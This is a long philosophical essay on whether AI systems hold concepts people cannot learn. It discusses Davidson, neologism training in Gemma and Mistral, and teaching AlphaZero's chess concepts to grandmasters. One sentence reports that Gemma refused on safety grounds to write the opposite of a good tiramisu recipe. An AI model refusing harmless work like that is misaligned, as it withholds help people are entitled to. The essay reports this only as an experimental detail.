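Donald Davidson (1973), in *On the very idea of a conceptual scheme*, argued that there is no basis for supposing that people or other creatures have profoundly different systems of concepts. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he associated each conceptual scheme with a set of languages that can be translated into one another. A completely different scheme would then belong to a language that nobody could translate into ours. But someone who meets an unknown language has to work out the speakers' meanings and beliefs together. If she can't attribute any to them, she has no good reason to think that they are speaking. Davidson concluded that no one could ever have good grounds for attributing a completely different scheme to other people.

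Interpretability researchers face a version of this problem, because a feature that no one can label may only be responding to unrelated things. Calling it an alien concept could then hide the fact that researchers have failed to find any concept there.

Cappelen and Dever reply that Davidson's method may produce no translation even when it applies. People might recognise that a creature was behaving intelligently and sorting objects into categories, and still find that none of their own categories matched the creature's. They also reply that in other cases the method might not apply at all, because it depends on finding beliefs, desires and rational action. They think current AI systems have nothing like desires, and have beliefs only by analogy.

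The first reply is stronger for neural networks than for visitors from another planet, because an interpreter of a network has evidence that doesn't depend on translation. She can suppress the hospital's feature and check whether the predictions get worse, test whether the feature also predicts illness at a second hospital, and look for a similar feature in a model that other engineers trained separately. None of these tests requires her to say what the patients have in common. If the feature passed all of them, she would have good reason to think that it corresponds to something real, which Davidson's interpreter could never establish about an untranslatable language.

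The second reply is riskier for anyone who believes in alien concepts, because one might conclude that a system with no beliefs or desires has no concepts either. Eklund notes that people could find it useful to talk as if AI systems had contents when, strictly speaking, they have none.

Davidson's argument is also strongest against a complete failure of translation, which interpreters are unlikely to encounter. The hospital's model and its interpreter both work with ages, diagnoses and potassium levels. Given that shared background, a single concept that nobody can translate is much easier to make sense of than a complete failure. A few such concepts would refute the strong principle of explanatory optimism if they were important to what the model did.

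### Richardson's definition in terms of understanding

Eklund's book *Alien Structure* (2024) asks whether reality might have a structure that human languages can't present. In a review of the book, Mahant (2025) distinguishes the alien from the merely unfamiliar, which people can make familiar by studying it. Eklund accepts that people can describe alien structure indirectly. For instance, if angels had a word "flurg", English speakers could introduce a word for whatever "flurg" refers to. But he argues that English speakers still wouldn't represent it the way the angels do.

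Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, replies that people could copy the angels' way of representing things as well. They could stipulate that their new word has a form that preserves whatever matters in the form of the angels' word. The underlying idea is a structure-preserving map. If $*_F$ is how one language combines its parts, and $*_G$ is how the other does, then a map $h$ between them preserves structure when

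$$h(a *_F b) = h(a) *_G h(b)$$

Combining two parts and then translating the result must give the same thing as translating the parts and then combining them. Geiger and colleagues use a similar requirement to test whether a network implements an algorithm. But they have to produce the translation and check it, while Richardson allows people to stipulate that a suitable form exists without being able to say what it is. Richardson admits this may be impossible in practice and claims only that nothing rules it out in principle.

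Even if the stipulation succeeded, the speakers would still lack what Richardson distinguishes as direct understanding. People understand a sentence indirectly when they know, believe or perceive that it means a certain thing. They understand it directly when hearing it makes them believe or entertain what it means. An English speaker could know that an angel's sentence says something about flurgs, and so understand it indirectly, but be unable to have the thought the angel was expressing.

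Richardson therefore calls a language alien if directly understanding all of it requires mental resources that people don't use for human languages, or familiar resources used in a fundamentally different way. Similarly, a feature of reality is alien if a mind can represent it only with resources that human languages don't require.

This fits the hospital example. The nurse knows that a signal from the model means a patient has the condition, but he can only think about the condition through the model. The doctor who has learned to recognise the patients comes closer to understanding it directly. The same point also explains why a new word can seem to achieve both a lot and very little, since it lets people talk about something without enabling them to think about it as the machine does.

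A language can be alien by Richardson's definition and still be learnable by people. If understanding human languages never requires mental images, then a language that speakers could understand only by forming images would be alien, but people can form images and might learn it. A concept that no human could acquire would have to depend on a resource that people lack or don't have enough of. Richardson thinks there may be facts of this kind but doesn't try to identify any. Finding them would take research on human memory, attention and imagination, as well as on machines.

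### Natural abstraction

How many of an AI system's concepts people already share depends partly on where concepts come from. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, some ways of dividing up the world are so useful for understanding it that very different minds will arrive at them. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) expects that most human concepts will have faithful and reasonably short translations into a powerful AI system's internal concepts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had argued that such a system's thoughts would not be made of human concepts. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view a 10% to 20% chance of being basically correct.

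In his reply to Wentworth, Yudkowsky expects some concepts to differ more than others between humans and AI systems. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI system, because the concept of electrons helps to predict the natural world. He expects larger differences in concepts about possible actions, and the largest in concepts that depend partly on the thinker's own nature. One of his examples is "easy to understand". Whether something is easy to understand depends on who is trying, and a machine that never experiences effort might have no such concept.

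Wentworth and Yudkowsky mainly discuss whether machines will have human concepts, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask whether humans can acquire the machine's concepts. A system could have every human concept and thousands more that people could never learn, so the natural abstraction hypothesis could be entirely correct about human concepts without ruling out alien ones. To rule them out, it would also have to apply in the other direction, so that people who studied the world for long enough would arrive at the machine's concepts.

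The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that the answer depends on the type of concept. A system that got better and better at recognising dogs might end up relying on the features that people use, because there may be no better ones. Theoretical concepts are more likely to differ from human ones. People have replaced much of the ancient Greeks' physics but still have much the same concept of a dog, and a system that surpassed human physicists would probably continue replacing concepts. The essay adds that people invent some concepts for a particular activity. Nobody would think of a pawn without chess, so a system with tasks of its own might invent concepts that people had never had any reason to form.

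This seems more promising than asking whether AI as a whole is alien. It also suggests that reassuring results about dogs and chairs may be weak evidence about the concepts an advanced system would use in physics or medicine. Still, a new theoretical concept isn't necessarily an alien one. In the essay's example, a modern physicist tries to explain electronics to people in the year 500. They would find it very hard to follow, but their descendants learned it.

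### Whether networks and people converge

The networks that learned modular addition are a small example of convergence, since studies have repeatedly found that they place numbers on circles. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that convergence also happens on a much larger scale, and that as AI models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. One of their tests measured whether images that a vision model treats as similar have captions that a language model treats as similar. Better language models agreed more closely with the vision models. But the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the researchers left open whether this should count as strong or weak alignment.

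Part of such a trend may come from how researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making a network wider or deeper can by itself raise similarity scores. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of representations disappeared, but models still agreed to a significant extent about which items were close neighbours. This supports a more modest claim than the original, namely that models increasingly agree about which items resemble each other.

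Du, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave models sets of three objects and asked which was the odd one out. From 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects, they worked out 66 dimensions along which the models seemed to compare them. People could interpret these dimensions, and the objects formed groups similar to those found in human judgements. This is fairly direct evidence that models and people share concepts, but it concerns familiar objects, where even Yudkowsky's view allows that they might.

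The models may also have learned these similarities from people. Language models train on human-written text, so they would pick up many human concepts even if the structure of the world did not favour them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need systems that learned about the same things without human descriptions or labels. If those systems also arrived at human concepts, the case for natural abstraction would be much stronger.

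Similarity scores are also averages, so they can hide the concepts that matter most here. A medical model could agree with doctors about nearly every disease and still base its most important predictions on a feature that no doctor could learn to recognise. If ten separately trained models all had the feature, that would be good evidence that it tracked something real about patients, but people might still be unable to learn it.

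A low score also would not show that humans cannot acquire a concept. These tests compare a machine's concepts with the ones people have now, so at best they estimate the size of the remainder $C_M \setminus C_H$. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and any concept it developed that human players lacked would count toward this remainder, even if a grandmaster could learn it from a few well-chosen positions.

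## Naming and borrowing a machine's concept

People who haven't yet learned a machine's concept may still need to talk about it. The hospital's interpreter has to tell the doctors something about the 40 patients now, and no existing word means what she wants to say. Cappelen and Dever suggest two options, which they call bridging and integration. Bridging means looking for a concept the doctors already have that corresponds well enough to the model's. Integration means bringing the model's concept into the doctors' language, usually with a new word.

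### Bridging to a familiar concept

The easiest way to link a person's concept to a model's is through similarity. Frege thought it unlikely that two people attach exactly the same sense to a name, but they can communicate if the senses are close. The label "elderly kidney patients" links a doctor's concept to a model's in this way. She can apply the label to new patients without the model, draw conclusions from it and combine it with her other concepts, so she shows most of the signs of grasping a concept. But the concept she grasps is only similar to the model's, because the label fits the model's group only roughly. When the model classifies a patient differently than she does, she will probably think it has made a mistake, even if it is sorting patients just as it always has.

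Other bridges rely on overlap. A description of a painting conveys only some of what the painting shows. If all 40 patients had damaged kidneys and something else that nobody could describe, "damaged kidneys" would be true of them but incomplete. The model's concept might also be cruder than the doctors'. If it lumped together two diseases that the doctors distinguish, they could express it as "one or the other".

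Cappelen and Dever are most interested in cases with neither similarity nor overlap. Some philosophers think that "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, so no statement can translate it. "I am in pain" still works as a substitute, because reporting a pain and expressing one play similar roles in conversation. For an AI system, people could likewise look for a content of their own that plays the same role as the system's. The hospital's feature raises a patient's predicted risk, so a doctor could read it as "this patient needs watching". She would then know what to conclude when the feature fires, but not which patients it fires on or why. Cappelen and Dever add that philosophers usually describe the role of content in terms of human action and rationality, and would have to generalise that account before relying on it for machines.

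### Two meanings for a new word

Suppose the staff start calling the patients "gloobish", a word Cappelen and Dever made up for such cases. It could mean "has whatever feature the model picks out". Cappelen and Dever call this semantic deference, because the word's meaning includes a reference to the model. Or the staff could use the model only to settle which property the word stands for, and the word would then mean just that property. This is metasemantic deference. Metasemantics is the study of what gives words their meanings, and here the model helps do that without being part of the meaning.

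Šekrst and Geld mention a similar case from the philosopher Saul Kripke. The length of a stick in Paris once fixed how long a metre was, but "one metre" didn't mean "as long as that stick". Heating the stick would have made it longer than a metre. We can test "gloobish" in the same way by asking whether the patients would still have been gloobish if the hospital had never built the model. With semantic deference they wouldn't, because there would have been no model to pick anything out. With metasemantic deference they would, provided the word stands for a condition of the patients.

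Semantic deference is easy but gives people very little. Cappelen and Dever point out that anyone can stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening of the *Iliad* means in Greek. Someone who knows no Greek gains nothing from this beyond what they would get from quoting the line. The nurse who runs the model on every record would gain about as much from "gloobish", which would be a shorter way of saying "flagged by the model". He could combine the word with his other concepts, but he couldn't use it to say that the model was wrong.

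With metasemantic deference, he could say that the model wrongly flagged the healthy patient with the mistyped laboratory value, and he could distinguish being gloobish from being flagged. These are two of the marks of grasp, but he has them only weakly, since he couldn't tell which patients the model had flagged by mistake. Neither kind of deference would let him recognise a gloobish patient unaided or say what in a record counts as evidence.

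Metasemantic deference also requires a definite property for the word to stand for. Nothing inside the hospital's model determines whether the feature represents patients with a condition or records that report one. The staff can decide that their word applies to people, but its meaning would then come from their decision rather than from anything they found in the model.

### Whether people can defer to a machine

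Cappelen and Dever have two doubts about metasemantic deference to AI. First, deferring to someone may involve respecting them and thinking that they know more about the subject. Burge's patient accepts correction about arthritis because he thinks his doctor understands it. An AI system may not know anything in that way, and respecting it may not make sense. Second, deference may fix meanings only among people. If a machine's contents arise in a quite different way, human deference may not be enough to connect people's words to those contents.

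*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* suggests a more basic problem. It argues that a language model's words have no literal meaning, because literal meaning requires certain intentions that models cannot plausibly have. It also denies that deference could replace those intentions. If this is right, a model's word has no meaning for people to borrow. But the hospital's staff only need the model's feature to respond to some property they can name, whether or not the model means anything by its output.

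If the feature doesn't respond to any such property, the new word may be empty. *Semantic Deference and Groundedness* (Thuns 2020) discusses François Recanati's view that a chain of deference must end with someone who uses the word without deferring. In one example, the members of a sect say that Jesus Christ and John Lennon are "alpha-enlightened". If every member leaves the meaning to somebody else, and even the guru doesn't understand the phrase, then on Recanati's view they haven't said anything true or false. "Gloobish" could be empty in the same way if the doctors deferred to the interpreter, she deferred to the model, and the feature fired on unrelated cases.

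Thuns rejects Recanati's requirement as a rule about meaning because experts can defer to one another in a circle. Thuns thinks the requirement could survive only if people could defer to idealised future speakers. Thuns also separates deferring to someone about what a word means from relying on their judgement. For example, a person hunting deer can follow a silent hunter who has spotted the signs, and no word gets its meaning from this. The nurse relies on the model in much the same way whenever he acts on one of its flags, whatever he means by "gloobish".

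The staff could avoid most of these difficulties by not deferring to the model. Thuns notes that Hilary Putnam thought the meaning of "water" ultimately depends on the stuff itself and not on chemists. Similarly, the staff could use "gloobish" for whatever condition the 40 patients share, and treat the model as the instrument that found them. Cappelen and Dever accept that deference is only one route to integration, and this route seems better for the hospital. But it works only if the patients share a condition. If all they have in common is a high total on a formula with 20,000 terms, the staff will need the formula to determine when the word applies.

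### Concepts that extend into a device

In their book on making AI intelligible, Cappelen and Dever consider whether a person could have a concept partly through a device. The idea comes from Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a mind can extend beyond the body. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful facts in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers think he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, just as other people believe it before they recall it. They note that Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, trusts what he finds in it, and accepted each entry when he wrote it.

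The speakers in Putnam's and Burge's examples already rely on experts for some of their concepts. Cappelen and Dever put an AI system in the experts' place and suggest that people might incorporate such a system into their own thinking. If the nurse carried the hospital's model on his phone, checked it immediately for every patient and always trusted it, he would be like Clark and Chalmers's Otto in those three respects. Unlike Otto, he would not have accepted the information before looking it up, because the model's verdict on each new patient would be new to him. Clark and Chalmers weren't sure that prior acceptance was necessary.

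One mark of grasping a concept is being able to apply it without consulting the system. A defender of the extended mind could object that this unfairly excludes the nurse, since the system is now part of him. But he still couldn't explain what in a record supports the verdict, and he would have no way to check it. This matters if people want to understand an AI system in order to supervise it, because someone who takes the system's judgements as their own loses the separate point of view that might have let them notice a mistake.

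### Training a new word into a language model

Some researchers have tried to create words that people and language models can both use. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that interpretability is a communication problem and that people need new words for machine concepts. For example, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether text was positive or negative, and people called it the "sentiment neuron". That familiar label makes it easy to forget that what the neuron tracks may differ from the human idea of sentiment, and a new word would remind people of this. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in existing words may always be possible, but a single word is easier to build on. People who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would find it hard to talk about houseboats and courthouses.

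A language model stores an embedding for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. This is a list of numbers that enters the network whenever the word occurs in the text. To teach the model a new word, Hewitt and colleagues add an entry to the vocabulary and start it off with the embedding of an ordinary word, such as "ensure". They then freeze the rest of the model and train only the new embedding. Each training example consists of a prompt $x$ that contains the new word, a chosen response $y_c$ that fits the concept and a rejected response $y_r$ that doesn't. Training reduces the average of

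$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_c\mid x)}{p(y_r\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_0(y_c\mid x)}{p_0(y_r\mid x)}\right]\right)-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y_c\mid x)}{p_0(y_c\mid x)}\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives a response with the current embedding, $p_0$ is the probability it gave at the start, $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The first term falls as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The second falls as the chosen response becomes more likely in its own right. Hewitt and colleagues added it because in early runs both responses were becoming less likely and the model's text deteriorated. Since nothing else in the model changes, it behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt leaves out the new word.

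They tested the method on Gemma 2B, a small open model. One new word replaced "ensure" in requests for responses of 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000 words. On the test questions, Gemma's responses never fell within either range when the request used "ensure", but they fell within the requested range much more often with the new word.

Another new word was used to request variety. Gemma had to guess a whole number from 1 to 9, and the researchers calculated its chance of hitting a randomly chosen target within a given number of tries. Random guessing would succeed 69% of the time within 10 tries and over 99% within 40. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after 100 tries. The new word made its guesses much more varied and greatly increased its chance of success.

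The words for length and variety show that people can teach a model human concepts. Only one of the new words was meant to give people one of Gemma's concepts. Gemma answered each question several times and scored its own answers, and the researchers trained the word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers requested as "extremely" what the word meant, and 3.2 to answers requested as the opposite. When asked for the opposite of a good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused on safety grounds, and refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest. The word clearly captures something about Gemma's scoring, but the gap is small, and part of what it captures may just be the difference between answering and refusing.

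### Asking a model what its new word means

A model that has learned a word from examples can sometimes describe what the word means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, call this self-verbalisation. They discovered it while teaching Gemma-3-4B a new word for single-sentence answers. When they asked for synonyms, Gemma replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" as one synonym.

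Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma for "a lack answer", and the average length of its responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its whole recipe for tiramisu was a few words long, ending with "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also shortened the responses of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger model that had never learned the neologism, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it has the same effect on models as the new word, though to people the two words seem unrelated.

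They turned this experiment into a general method, the plug-in test. It replaces the new word in a prompt with the model's own description of it and measures whether the model behaves the same way. The score is the share of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples that the description closes:

$$\frac{\text{score with the description} - \text{normal score}}{\text{score of the training examples} - \text{normal score}}$$

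By this measure, "lack" closed about 65% of the gap. For longer descriptions, the researchers gave Gemma a questionnaire with twelve questions about each word, and Gemini turned the answers into an instruction. They tested seven words on 100 new questions each:

| What the training examples had in common | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
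| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

These are impressive results for a model that had never seen a description of the words. But the highest score in the table, for wrong answers, is also the most suspicious. The training examples came from a model told to give factually wrong or otherwise incorrect answers. The description instead called for Gemma to reply with a random word or a string of characters, make spelling mistakes, or refuse. Such responses aren't correct, so they scored even higher than the training examples. Someone who read the description would have learned a concept of incoherent answers rather than wrong ones.

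The descriptions may also include clues that Gemma never put into words. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini based part of the instruction on how often Gemma used "like" in its answers to the questionnaire. If so, Gemini was describing Gemma's behaviour, as any observer could. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this research, acknowledges that nobody yet knows when models can describe what they have learned in this way.

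Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the training on a different model, Mistral 7B, where each new word has an embedding of 4,096 numbers. For short answers, a new word closed 95.5% of the gap and plain English closed 94.8%. For answers suitable for children, a new word closed 69.2% and plain English closed 85.7%. Like these, most tests so far use concepts people can already name, so they show that the method works but not that it is needed.

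Combining the words was harder. When Park and colleagues asked for both at once, the word for short answers closed 84.5% of its gap, but the word for children's answers closed only 23.4%. After Hewitt and colleagues trained on many different phrasings of the request, their average score for pairs of words rose from 52% to 76%. When asked to explain the word for children's answers, Mistral sometimes produced made-up words, such as "poornessily". Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to produce the new word.

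### Steering with a word one does not understand

Training gives the new word a meaning for the model, but a person gets only a label to type. Hewitt and colleagues concede in their first paper that being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it. Cappelen and Dever likewise discuss a property that people could name but perhaps never grasp.

In the clearest example, from the follow-up study, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word on responses to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than to a reference response. High probability under Gemini is much closer to a machine concept than flattery or brevity, since people don't know in any detail what makes a text likely for Gemini. When the researchers used the word, 67% of the responses were more probable than the reference, compared with 28% when they gave the model five examples in the prompt. Only 4% of the responses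 were short when the researchers asked for answers that were both likely and full of numbers, so the word wasn't just producing short responses.

So a person could reliably ask for likely answers without knowing what those answers had in common. For that person, the word would mean something like "whatever makes the model answer that way", which is semantic deference. They could combine the word with others, but they couldn't identify a likely answer themselves or explain why one answer was likelier than another.

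Passing the plug-in test doesn't show that a description fills this gap, because the test measures the description's effect on a model. The word "lack" does fairly well on the test but would teach a person almost nothing. Šekrst and Geld's objection to verbalisers applies here too, since a description can produce the right result without being true. They borrow a term from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who called a belief sensitive when the person wouldn't hold it if it were false. A belief based only on a plug-in score isn't sensitive, because a false description might have scored just as well. A more informative test would be to give people the description and see whether they could then sort new responses correctly.

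The objection is right that the word isn't enough, but a learned word can help people investigate the concept. Biologists talked about genes for decades before they knew what genes were made of, and having the word helped them to ask. Park and colleagues used their new word to ask Mistral for answers that were "not" suitable for children and then for "anti" versions, and the answers became steadily more technical. Someone who didn't know what the word meant could have learned a good deal from that sequence. Hewitt and colleagues also say that a successful new word should be within reach of the person learning it, an idea they take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who was interested in what learners can do with help but not yet alone.

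The hospital's interpreter could train the word "gloobish" into a language model, using records on which the feature fires as the chosen responses and other records as the rejected ones. She could then ask the language model for new gloobish records and records that were almost gloobish. It might have learned something slightly different, so she would need to run each record through the hospital's model to check whether the feature fired. The doctors would then have far more than 40 examples to study.

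## Experiments in teaching machine concepts to people

The hospital's doctors might learn what "gloobish" means from a large enough set of examples. Researchers have tried this kind of teaching with AlphaZero, which plays chess far better than any person. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many familiar chess concepts in its network (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues later looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

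### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses those estimates to explore how the game might continue. For any position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assume that AlphaZero often prefers a line because some concept is more strongly present in it, such as the activity of its pieces. They treat the concept as a direction $v$ in the network's activations and look for it by solving

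$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_{t,j}^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \text{ and } j$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_{t,j}^{-}$ is the activations at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at move $j$. The product $v \cdot z$ measures how strongly the concept is present. The inequalities require the concept to be more strongly present in the preferred line at every step, and the researchers reverse them for things AlphaZero plays to avoid, such as losing a piece. As in a sparse autoencoder, keeping $\lVert v \rVert_1$ small pushes most entries to zero, which here leaves out irrelevant information. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities as written, so the method needs a further condition to exclude it. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on a solution that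 is only locally best.

This method doesn't require labeled positions, but the researchers tested it on concepts they could label. For the presence of particular pieces, the inequalities held for 99% of new positions in the layer they mainly studied, and about ten examples were often enough to find the direction. For concepts built into the chess engine Stockfish, the inequalities held for 76% of new positions.

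The researchers looked for new concepts in positions where AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it chose different moves, because AlphaZero had probably learned late in training whatever caused the difference. Many of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar, so they applied two filters.

The first filter tested whether another AI system could learn the concept. For each direction, the researchers collected "prototypes", positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line satisfied the inequalities. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers trained it to match the final version's choices on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. They trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to measure how much training on a stronger player's choices would help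 regardless of the concept. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from games between grandmasters. From each set they derived a list of basic directions, $u_i^{a}$ for AlphaZero and $u_i^{h}$ for humans, and measured how well the first $k$ directions in each list could reconstruct $v$:

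$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{h} \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{a} \Big\rVert^2$$

The score is positive if AlphaZero's games reconstruct the concept better than human games do. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both filters.

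A positive score means that a direction fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. Humans may still have the concept, since grandmasters might understand an idea but rarely play it, perhaps because it takes too much calculation to use safely. Schut and colleagues accept that judgements of novelty are partly subjective, and that a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones.

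### Teaching four grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but doesn't reveal who got which score. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they chose a move in each position. In the second, they saw the same positions with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they chose moves in new positions that exemplified the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Nobody described the concepts to the players or told them which puzzles shared a concept.

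| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One of the concepts combines improving one's own pieces with provoking weaknesses in the opponent's position. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The apparently wasted move helps White because, with Black's pawn one square further forward, White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. The same sacrifice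 would lose if the pawn had stayed where it was. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever" and added that the pawn would also give White a target for an attack. In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero prepared to push a pawn that was sheltering its own king, which the grandmaster described as "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

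Another concept involves giving up material to gain space. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the teaching and explained the plan well after seeing the solution. In a later puzzle, the same player considered AlphaZero's move, a pawn advance, but rejected it because one reply seemed to let Black keep an extra pawn. Schut and colleagues conclude that the player probably hadn't learned this concept.

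### How much the grandmasters learned

The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance very unlikely to explain the gain. But that error looks too low. If eight of the thirteen changes were positive, two were negative, and they sum to the 11 extra puzzles in the table, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero, so the evidence is suggestive but much weaker than the published figure implies.

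A bigger problem is that the study describes no comparison group for the grandmasters. The AI students had one, which trained on random positions. No grandmaster studied random positions from AlphaZero's games or did two batches of puzzles without seeing any solutions. The new puzzles might have been easier, or the players might have learned something general, such as to distrust the natural move. Schut and colleagues consider the second possibility and reply that top players routinely look for moves that aren't obvious, so a reminder would help them less than it would weaker players.

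That may be true, but their own results with AI students suggest otherwise. A student trained on one concept's prototypes improved more on random positions than a student trained on random positions did. So the AI students learned something beyond the concept from the prototypes, and the grandmasters could have too. A good control group would be players who studied equally surprising AlphaZero moves that had no concept in common.

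The scores may also be a poor measure of whether people have a concept. They measure how well people predict AlphaZero's moves, and someone can have a concept and still predict badly. The 2023 version reports that in the last phase, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, suggests that people often know an idea and see it in a position but miss a critical move several steps later. On that view, the grandmasters failed the early puzzles because they calculate less well than AlphaZero, and they may have had the concepts before the teaching began.

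Of the signs that someone has grasped a concept, the players best showed the ability to apply it to new cases, because they chose moves in unfamiliar positions without AlphaZero's help. But they were wrong more than half the time, and the new positions came from the same pool as the ones they had studied. Their comments also contain real reasoning, such as the remark about the pawn as a target, but that remark explains why one move was good in one position, and the player made it after seeing AlphaZero's analysis.

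The study provides hardly any evidence about the other marks. Nobody asked the players to say when a concept didn't apply, or to spot a position where AlphaZero had misapplied it. They also couldn't show that they distinguished one concept from another, because they never learned which puzzles went together. One could test this by mixing prototypes of several concepts and asking players to sort them. If they couldn't, they probably learned to play a little more like AlphaZero without acquiring any particular concept.

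Schut and colleagues say it may not be clear exactly what their two main examples have in common from AlphaZero's perspective. They measured how the new direction relates to concepts people can label, and found links to controlling space and recapturing pieces. They also described the concept in words, but warn that the description may not capture it fully. Teaching by example, as chess coaches often do, let them avoid having to define the concept. But several different ideas fit any small set of positions, so neither the players nor the researchers can be sure that they have settled on AlphaZero's.

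The study still counts against the most pessimistic view. Lifelong chess players could follow AlphaZero's plans once they saw them, and found the plans new and good. But the filters selected concepts that a weaker network could learn from a few examples, so the results can't show whether people could have learned any of the concepts the filters removed.

### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

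The AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a standard that includes the missing comparison. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes his three criteria for machine learning. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as a set of rules. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it can teach what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied only the data.

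In a 2018 experiment by Stephen Muggleton and colleagues, a program learned a concept from examples and wrote it down as a short theory in logic. People who read the theory classified new cases more accurately than they did without it. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, a 2020 follow-up by Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, describes the experiment as the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning.

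Ai and colleagues wanted to know whether such explanations could also do harm. They measure the effect of an explanation as

$$E = C_{\text{explained}} - C_{\text{unaided}}$$

where $C_{\text{explained}}$ is people's average accuracy on new cases after briefly studying the explanation, and $C_{\text{unaided}}$ is the accuracy of people who learned without it. A negative result means that people would have been better off working things out for themselves.

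The participants played a game in which a player wins by controlling three cells on one island or three cells with the same resource. The game is equivalent to noughts and crosses, with islands and resources corresponding to the lines of the grid, but people don't recognise it and so can't rely on what they already know. A program learned a winning strategy, and the researchers turned its rules into text and pictures. In terms of noughts and crosses, the rule for winning in two moves is to find a move that leaves the player with two pairs and the opponent with none, where a pair is two marks in a line whose third square is empty.

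The idea of a pair makes the rules easier to follow, because a player only has to count pairs. An earlier program had learned equally correct rules without this idea, but anyone following them would have to imagine each possible move and the replies to it.

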